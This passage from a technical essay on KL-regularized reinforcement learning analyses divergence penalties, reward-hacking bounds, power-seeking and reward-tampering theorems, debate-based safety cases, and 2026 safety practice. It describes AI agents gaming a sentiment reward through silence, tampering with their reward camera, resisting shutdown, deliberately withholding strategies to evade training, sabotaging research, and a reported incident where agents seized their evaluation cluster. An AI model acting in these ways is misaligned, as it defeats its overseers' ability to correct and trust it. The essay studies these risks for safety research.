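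More training data barely helps. It only reduces the number of simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral base model wrote the student's. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and this score was the agent's reward. The base model was also the reference for the agent's KL budget.

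They first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a workable value. Either the agent learned nothing, or it found a rewarding strategy and the reward far outweighed the penalty. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a given divergence over a 256-token episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They kept three agents for each budget, after discarding a fourth 10-nat agent that earned much less reward than the others.

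The agents learned to stay silent. An empty line from the teacher usually led to an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent could stay silent reliably and also switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it used most of the budget to move toward silence but only partly succeeded.

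GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Share judged better |
|---|---|
| Untrained model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% |
| Untrained model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (roughly exp(10)) real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is opening up. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, even though it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

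They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem, because the base model and the training were both too weak. The theorem assumes that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the experiment didn't test that assumption. The theorem also concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can run. The experiment does show that fine-tuning can move a real language model to a simple, unwanted pattern with little KL divergence. Because the reward was crude, the judge's verdicts are not evidence that 10 nats would do similar damage under a better reward.

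As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible explanation of people's behavior, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those still considered plausible, the policy is never further from the people than from this reference model. They don't know how to build a practical version. The model would also sometimes ask for help instead of acting, and could prevent the policy from doing much better than people.

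### Why the total counts

The silent teacher also shows why divergence per token can be misleading. Most of the agent's divergence came from its first few lines. Once a transcript contained several empty lines, the base model itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added very little divergence.

Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total KL budget the same, so the average divergence per token fell. Yet silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because the longer conversation left more time after the switch.

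The limit on rare behavior also depends on the total for the whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer totals 5 nats, which permits a behavior that the reference model shows once in a million answers to occur up to 41% of the time. An agent's 10,000-token trajectory totals 100 nats, which permits any behavior that the reference model would show more than once in about 10⁴³ trajectories.

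### Penalties that count large ratios more heavily

KL divergence makes rare behavior cheap because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. If a policy makes a response 22,000 times as likely as before, each use of that response contributes only 10 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − 1

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes the general inequality p ≤ √[q(1 + χ²)], where q is a behavior's probability under the reference policy, p is its probability under the new policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. By Mroueh's formula, best-of-1,000 sampling has a chi-squared divergence of at most 499, so a behavior with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most 2.2%. The limit from KL divergence was 48%, and the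 actual maximum is 0.1%.

Rényi divergences form a family that includes both measures. For an order α above 1,

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log{ Σ π(y|x)^α · π₀(y|x)^(1−α) } / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The same budget therefore becomes stricter as the order rises. For a one-in-a-million behavior, the highest possible probabilities are:

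| Budget | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 4 | Rényi, infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.007% | 0.0003% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 15% | 5.7% | 2.2% |

An infinite-order budget gives any policy, converged or not, the kind of limit that a KL penalty guarantees only at π*.

A limit on total variation distance is one alternative that isn't stricter than a KL budget. This distance adds up the changes in probability and ignores probability ratios. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the people it imitates. The policy can take actions that the reference never takes, which a finite KL budget forbids.

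### Guarantees about true reward

A chi-squared penalty can also give a guarantee about true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under the reference model. Measure both in standard deviations from their reference averages. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can't shift the average of the remainder by more than √χ², so

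gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²] / ρ

If ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 4, a policy that gains 1.8 standard deviations of proxy reward gains at least (1.8 − 0.6 · 2)/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations of true reward. If it gains only 1 standard deviation of proxy reward, the bound is −0.25 and improvement is no longer guaranteed. The bound holds even with heavy tails, provided the variances are finite. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the matching penalty as √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a more accurate proxy needs a weaker penalty. Developers rarely know ρ, because measuring it requires the true reward.

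Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also arrive at the χ² divergence by asking how well a fixed set of comparisons covers a policy. They measure coverage by the policy's average probability ratio, which equals 1 + χ². In the four-response example, this ratio is 3.3 for a policy that always answers B and 100 for one that always answers D, so comparisons sampled from the reference model provide much better evidence about the policy that answers B.

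With a KL penalty, known guarantees depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that training could choose. Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which changes one line of DPO's loss to add a chi-squared penalty. They prove that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Their guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

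### Rényi penalties under heavy tails

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to heavy-tailed rewards whose probability of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1. A KL budget does not limit the average of such a reward, but a Rényi budget does. The limit grows as the budget raised to the power 1/θ. For θ = 0.5 and a large budget, it grows roughly as the square of the budget.

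This limit rules out unbounded proxy reward but doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward. It is also loose for small budgets, since it stays above zero even when the policy equals the reference model. Zhang and colleagues list as an open question whether its constants are sharp.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards made artificially heavy-tailed by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. A larger reward model provided the gold score. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the proxy reward kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and leveled off.

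In another experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model with sequences of raw tokens, which can get extreme scores even when they are nonsense. Under the KL penalty, a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell, while under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 it leveled off.

Both comparisons used β = 1 for every penalty. A Rényi divergence of order greater than 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might have prevented some of the collapse.

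### What the stricter penalties cost

Under a limit on chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, and drops every response below the threshold. For the four responses, the table compares it with a tilted distribution that has the same average reward, 1.65:

| | A | B | C | D | KL from reference, in nats | χ² from reference |
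|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 22.8% | 31.0% | 25.3% | 20.8% | 0.68 | 4.4 |
| Optimum under a chi-squared limit | 0% | 53.2% | 37.7% | 9.0% | 1.04 | 2.3 |

The chi-squared limit more than halves the probability of D. This helps if the reward model overrates D, but hurts if D is an excellent answer that the reference model seldom gives. Under this limit the policy also never gives A, the reference model's most common answer, whereas a KL penalty leaves every response with some probability.

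Stricter penalties are also harder to measure. A chi-squared estimate averages the probability ratios rather than their logarithms, so a few responses can dominate it, as with an estimate of Z. Laidlaw and colleagues train a separate discriminator network to estimate the divergence. In their tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, chi-squared penalties often led to higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

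## Judging whether a convergence-based safety argument applies

Limits derived from a KL budget hold wherever training ends, but convergence-based arguments apply only if it ends at an optimum. Some of these arguments are used to support claims of danger and others claims of safety, so a developer who shows that a run stopped short may have removed a reason for alarm or for confidence.

### Arguments that predict danger

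Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If the four outcomes have different rewards, and every way of assigning those rewards is equally likely, the best outcome requires staying on in three cases out of four. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this for environments with suitable symmetries. For most reward functions, the optimal policy keeps its options open, which they treat as a form of seeking power.

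The proof assumes that the agent picks the best outcome, but a weaker assumption is enough. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal changes the outcome it brings about. An agent that chooses each outcome with probability proportional to exp(r/β) is retargetable. Averaged over all assignments of the rewards, it keeps running 75% of the time at every β, because only the rewards make one outcome more likely than another.

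A reference model can provide a head start. Suppose that it shuts down 97% of the time and produces each of the other outcomes 1% of the time, and that the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the tilted distribution, another outcome then needs a reward lead of β log 97 to become more likely than shutdown:

| β | Lead needed | Share of reward functions for which another outcome overtakes shutdown |
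|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.57 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 70% |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 75% |

The prediction holds almost as well under a weak KL penalty as at the reward maximum, but it fails under a strong one, even if training reaches its target exactly. The theorem is also about how many reward functions the prediction holds for, and developers don't choose theirs at random.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that a sufficiently capable agent would try to take control of its own reward. In their example, a box displays a number that reflects how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. The agent's experience doesn't show whether its reward depends on the number on the box or only on what the camera sees. The agent can easily test this by holding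 a piece of paper with a higher number up to the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the agent has reason to secure the camera and stop people from interfering.

This argument assumes that the agent plans rationally and understands the value of an experiment. These assumptions are about how the agent acts, so a policy could meet them without having converged, as long as it pursues reward and is competent enough to find the plan and carry it out. A KL penalty doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. If the reference model would tamper once in a million attempts, and tampering adds 0.5 to the reward, the optimal policy π* tampers about 0.015% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. However, training can't reinforce tampering that the policy never tries, so the prediction is weaker when exploration is poor.

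*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a related worry based on observed behavior. Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He cites a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster that ran their evaluation. Because his argument starts from how existing models behave, it doesn't need a theorem showing that training converges to an optimum. Critics would have to dispute his reading of the incidents or how far they generalize.

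### A safety argument built on an equilibrium

Some arguments for safety also depend on training reaching an optimum. The conditioning hypothesis draws on the form of the optimal policy π*, and a proposal called debate relies on an equilibrium between two players.

In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still tell which side's argument holds up under criticism. To save time, the debaters follow a single branch of the argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, much as one game of Go shows which player is stronger without exploring every possible move.

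*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would have to show to rely on this method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper considers an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human labor, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The main fear is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

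The case rests on four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The claim about outcomes depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage takes. Suppose it takes 10, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about one in 9 million. If errors cluster, the chance can be as high as one in 10 with the same average rate. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error could be as harmful as possible, and they rely on resets to stop the agent from coordinating across runs.

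An equilibrium here is a pair of policies from which neither debater can gain by switching to a different policy alone. A local equilibrium rules out gains only from small changes. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about training into three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Proposed evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some efficient pair of models achieves an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof | The proof has to cover models with realistic computing power |
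| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable | Returns can diminish for other reasons |
| This local equilibrium is an approximate global equilibrium | Results on simpler games, and evidence that the models explored well | Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust evidence about exploration |

### Other causes of diminishing returns

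A penalty and a shrinking step size can flatten the curve at the same point. In the four-response example, multiplicative updates with a penalty of β = 1 settle at an average reward of 1.65. Now remove the penalty, start with a step size of 0.01 and shrink it by 1% after every step. All the steps together, however long training lasts, add up to

0.01 + 0.01 · 0.99 + 0.01 · 0.99² + … = 1

This run approaches the same policy, and its reward levels off at the same value. The reward has stopped rising only because the steps are now so small that the policy barely changes. The run has not found a local optimum of the reward, because one more step at the original size would add about 0.019.

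Developers can distinguish these causes by resuming training from the final checkpoint. If the reward rises when they restore the original step size, the schedule caused the plateau. If it rises only after they remove the KL penalty, the run had reached an optimum of the penalized objective. If neither change helps, the policy may be at an optimum of the reward itself, or it may never sample the responses it would need to improve.

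In games, a steady average score may not mean that training has converged. When two copies of one policy play a symmetric game, each wins half the time throughout training, whether or not the policy is improving. The protocol that Buhl and colleagues consider is asymmetric, with a prover that breaks an answer into subclaims and an estimator that assigns them probabilities. But their average scores could also hold steady while both players change.

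Buhl and colleagues anticipate much of this and don't require an exact equilibrium, which they consider out of reach for real training. Their theoretical standard is a computation, too large to run, in which human judges would check every branch of every argument. A system at an approximate equilibrium should give the same answers as a slightly disturbed version of that computation. This helps only if small disturbances leave most answers unchanged, and Buhl and colleagues are not yet sure how to show that.

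They also acknowledge the risk of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn high reward so that training can't reinforce it. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Ruling this out requires "exploration guarantees", which they call "a major gap". One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the prover wasn't holding back. They think robust guarantees will also need new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

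The proposed response to changing conditions is to keep training. During deployment, debate would evaluate every answer and action, and regular updates would train the model on the same reward as before. This can correct drift away from an equilibrium. But if exploration hacking kept the original run from reaching an equilibrium, more training on the same kind of samples might not fix the problem.

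The debate case requires developers to keep optimizing, whereas they stop ordinary preference training early because they distrust the reward. The case therefore depends on judges whose systematic errors stay small even as optimization continues. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

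### When a penalized optimum is near enough

If developers do add a KL penalty, their target is no longer the reward maximum, but it may be close. The distance is easy to bound. Let y_best be a response with the highest possible reward, r_max. A policy that always gives y_best has a KL divergence of log[1/π₀(y_best)] from the reference model. Since π* scores at least as well as that policy on the penalized objective,

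(average reward of π*) − β · KL(π* ‖ π₀) ≥ r_max − β log[1/π₀(y_best)]

KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it from the left-hand side can only make that side larger. Rearranging gives

**r_max − (average reward of π*) ≤ β log[1/π₀(y_best)]**

If several responses are equally good, their combined probability can replace π₀(y_best). This matters for long texts, where any one wording is extremely unlikely but correct answers as a group may be common. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives:

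| Reference probability of the best responses | Largest shortfall, β = 0.1 | Largest shortfall, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 1 in a million | No information | 0.14 |
| exp(−50) | No information | 0.50 |

The entries without information are those where the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall. For example, the bound is 5 at exp(−50) and β = 0.1.

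The bound can be very loose. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the reference model is right 1% of the time, then π* at β = 0.1 is right 99.6% of the time. Its shortfall is 0.004, while the bound is 0.46. But when the bound gives no information, π* can be poor. With the same reward and β, if the reference model is right once in a million tries, π* is right only 2.2% of the time.

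A real run may also miss π*. Keeping the KL term and subtracting the run's own loss on the penalized objective gives a bound for any policy:

r_max − (average reward of π) ≤ β { log[1/π₀(y_best)] + KL(π ‖ π*) − KL(π ‖ π₀) }

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference probability is 1%, so −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. A policy 4 nats from the reference model and 1 nat from π* then has a shortfall of at most 0.1 · (4.6 + 1 − 4) = 0.16.

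A small shortfall in average reward limits bad behavior only if the reward model scores bad responses well below good ones. If every unacceptable response scores at least 0.5 below the best response, a shortfall of 0.01 means that at most 2% of responses are unacceptable. If some unacceptable responses score only 0.01 below the best, the same shortfall allows every response to be unacceptable. If the reward model gives an unacceptable response the top score, maximizing reward makes that response more likely.

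### How a penalty moves an equilibrium

In a game, the penalty changes both players' best strategies. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) analyzes such a game. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. Two policies compete to produce the preferred response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, as in debate.

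Unlike a single score, a preference model can represent circular preferences. In one example, one group of people prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the remaining pairs. If the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third, and a small change in the group sizes changes the equilibrium only slightly. The same change can make the policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward switch entirely from one response to another.

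Munos and colleagues then add KL penalties. The payoff to a policy π against an opponent π′ becomes

P(π preferred to π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy there, which satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp[P(y preferred to π)/β]

The equilibrium policy is a tilted distribution in which a response's reward is its chance of beating that same policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an economics concept in which players choose better options more often but not always.

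A game with two possible answers shows how far the penalty can move the outcome. Suppose judges prefer an honest answer to a dishonest one 75% of the time, and the reference model is honest 10% of the time. Without a penalty, both players are always honest at equilibrium. With one, the odds of an honest answer are (0.1/0.9) · exp(0.25/β):

| β | Honest answers at the penalized equilibrium | Dishonest answers |
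|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

In this example, honesty is provably the only equilibrium of the original game. But a run that converges exactly to the equilibrium of the KL-regularized game at β = 0.1 is still dishonest 42.5% of the time.

Such a policy may still be an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Because it is a best response in the penalized game, no rival π′ can beat it with a probability of more than 1/2 plus

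β · [KL(π′ ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ π₀)]

At β = 0.1, this allows an always-honest rival an advantage of at most 0.16. Its actual advantage is 0.11, since it wins 61% of the time. Whether 0.11 is acceptable depends on how strongly judges favor honesty. Dividing the advantage by the margin of 0.25 gives the error rate of 42.5%. If judges preferred honest answers only 51% of the time, even an always-dishonest policy would give its best rival an advantage of just 0.01. A proof that approximate equilibria are honest therefore needs an explicit bound on how far they can be from an exact equilibrium.

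The same reasoning applies to each player in an asymmetric game. At a penalized equilibrium, a player who switched to always making one particular argument would gain at most β log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference model makes that argument. Debate is meant for questions that people find hard to judge, where the best reply may be a long argument that the reference model would almost never write. The bound is least likely to help on these questions, unless many versions of the argument would work equally well.

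The theorems about reaching these equilibria concern the penalized game. Munos and colleagues study Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains a policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/[β²(T + 1)]. At β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of at most 1 nat after about 800 steps. At β = 0.01, where the penalized equilibrium may be much closer to the original one, the same guarantee takes about 80,000 steps. Many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, while the latest policy may keep circling the equilibrium. This is a serious drawback because developers would have to store many large models to use the average.

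*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a faster rate for a related algorithm with a carefully chosen step size η. Each step divides the divergence by at least 1 + η, so with η = 0.1, going from 10 nats to 0.1 takes at most 49 steps. Both proofs assume that each update sets the policy's probabilities exactly, but training a neural network on samples doesn't do this.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the gap for an actual policy as the largest advantage any rival could gain, after accounting for the KL penalties. Training a rival against a frozen policy gives a lower bound on this gap, because a better rival might exist. Freezing the prover and training the estimator is a test of this type. If the safety argument is about the original game, the test should leave out the penalties. The penalized equilibrium in the example has a gap of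 zero with the penalties and 0.11 without them.

Munos and colleagues compared 14 summarization models in pairs, with the large language model PaLM 2 as judge. None of the others beat the best Nash-MD model, and the closest won 47% of the time against it. This is encouraging, but the comparison included only 13 other models, none of which was trained specifically to beat the Nash-MD model.

### A procedure for comparing a theorem with a run

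Someone with a theorem and a training run can compare them in five steps:

1. Name the optimum that the theorem requires. It might be the reward maximum, the tilted distribution or an equilibrium, and the theorem may allow some error.
2. Name the optimum that the run aimed at. This depends on β, the reference model, any resets and where the code applies the penalty. A limit on drift from a recent version of the policy doesn't change it.
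3. Measure the gap between the trained policy and the theorem's optimum, in the units that the theorem uses. If only one side of the gap has a bound, record which side.
4. Work out how quickly the conclusion weakens as the gap grows. An average error rate may rise gradually, but a claim that something never happens can fail at any distance above zero.
5. Repeat the check after any later fine-tuning, because developers deploy the final model.

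The original power-seeking theorem applies only to policies that maximize reward. The TMax terminal agent was trained toward that maximum with no KL penalty (β = 0), but it solved only 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Although it wasn't trained on those tasks, the result suggests that it was also far from always succeeding on its training tasks. The original theorem therefore doesn't apply to it.

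The version of the theorem for retargetable agents might apply. To find out, developers could train copies of the starting model with different rewards, give each copy a chance to shut down, and count how many keep running. If nearly all of them shut down whatever the reward, the starting model's behavior still dominates. If changing the reward readily changes whether a copy shuts down, the theorem's premise is more plausible, even though no copy is optimal. Any later stage of training could change the result. If the premise fails, that removes only one reason to expect power-seeking, and TMax's agent sometimes tried to cheat though it was far from optimal.

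Suppose a developer trains debaters in the two-answer game and needs an error rate of at most 1% for the safety argument. The theorem requires something close to the unpenalized equilibrium, but the training run aims at the penalized one. With a 75% preference for honesty and a reference model that is honest 10% of the time, even the penalized equilibrium meets the 1% limit only if β is below about 0.037. With a 51% preference, β has to be below about 0.0015.

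Even then, training has to reach the penalized equilibrium. If that equilibrium has an error rate of 1%, a policy whose KL divergence from it is 0.1 nats could be wrong up to 8% of the time. The conclusion weakens continuously as the divergence grows, but steeply. Later fine-tuning could raise the error rate in the same way, even if it moves the policy only slightly. So this debate argument would fail if the developer knew only that the curves had flattened. It might succeed with a small β, a clear preference for honesty, a strong test against new opponents, and continued debate training after any other changes.

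### What developers relied on in 2026

Buhl and colleagues describe their safety case as the first sketch to use theory about training techniques as its central evidence. Developers have mostly relied on other kinds of evidence. When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, it wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible". It aimed instead for a checkable argument that would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

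In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize safety cases for advanced AI from the perspective of engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear plants. They find that most of these cases concentrate on deployment and cover little of development. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design process, and that testing is only one part of the argument. By that standard, a safety case should explain how training shaped a model, which it could do without claiming that training reached an optimum.

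In September 2026, after the July incident, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed measures include cleaning training data, penalizing attempts to exploit the tests, attacking the sandboxes to find weaknesses, and monitoring agents with a system that can pause a run automatically. These measures don't depend on convergence, and most matter while a run is in progress.

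OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies on containment during training because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before wider release. If the containment works, it protects people whether the trained policy is near an optimum or far from one. The safety argument then depends on evidence that the sandbox and monitors are strong enough, and the July incident had already shown that sandboxing alone was not.

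Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make about a model subverting them: training gave it no incentive to do so, strong tests found no tendency to do so, it never did so during internal deployment, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. The first claim is closest to the theory of penalized training because it concerns the reward. But π* preserves the starting model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded responses, so removing the incentive would not remove a tendency toward subversion that the starting model already had. A run that did not end at π* could have made subversion more or less common, and developers would need the tests and deployment records to find out which.
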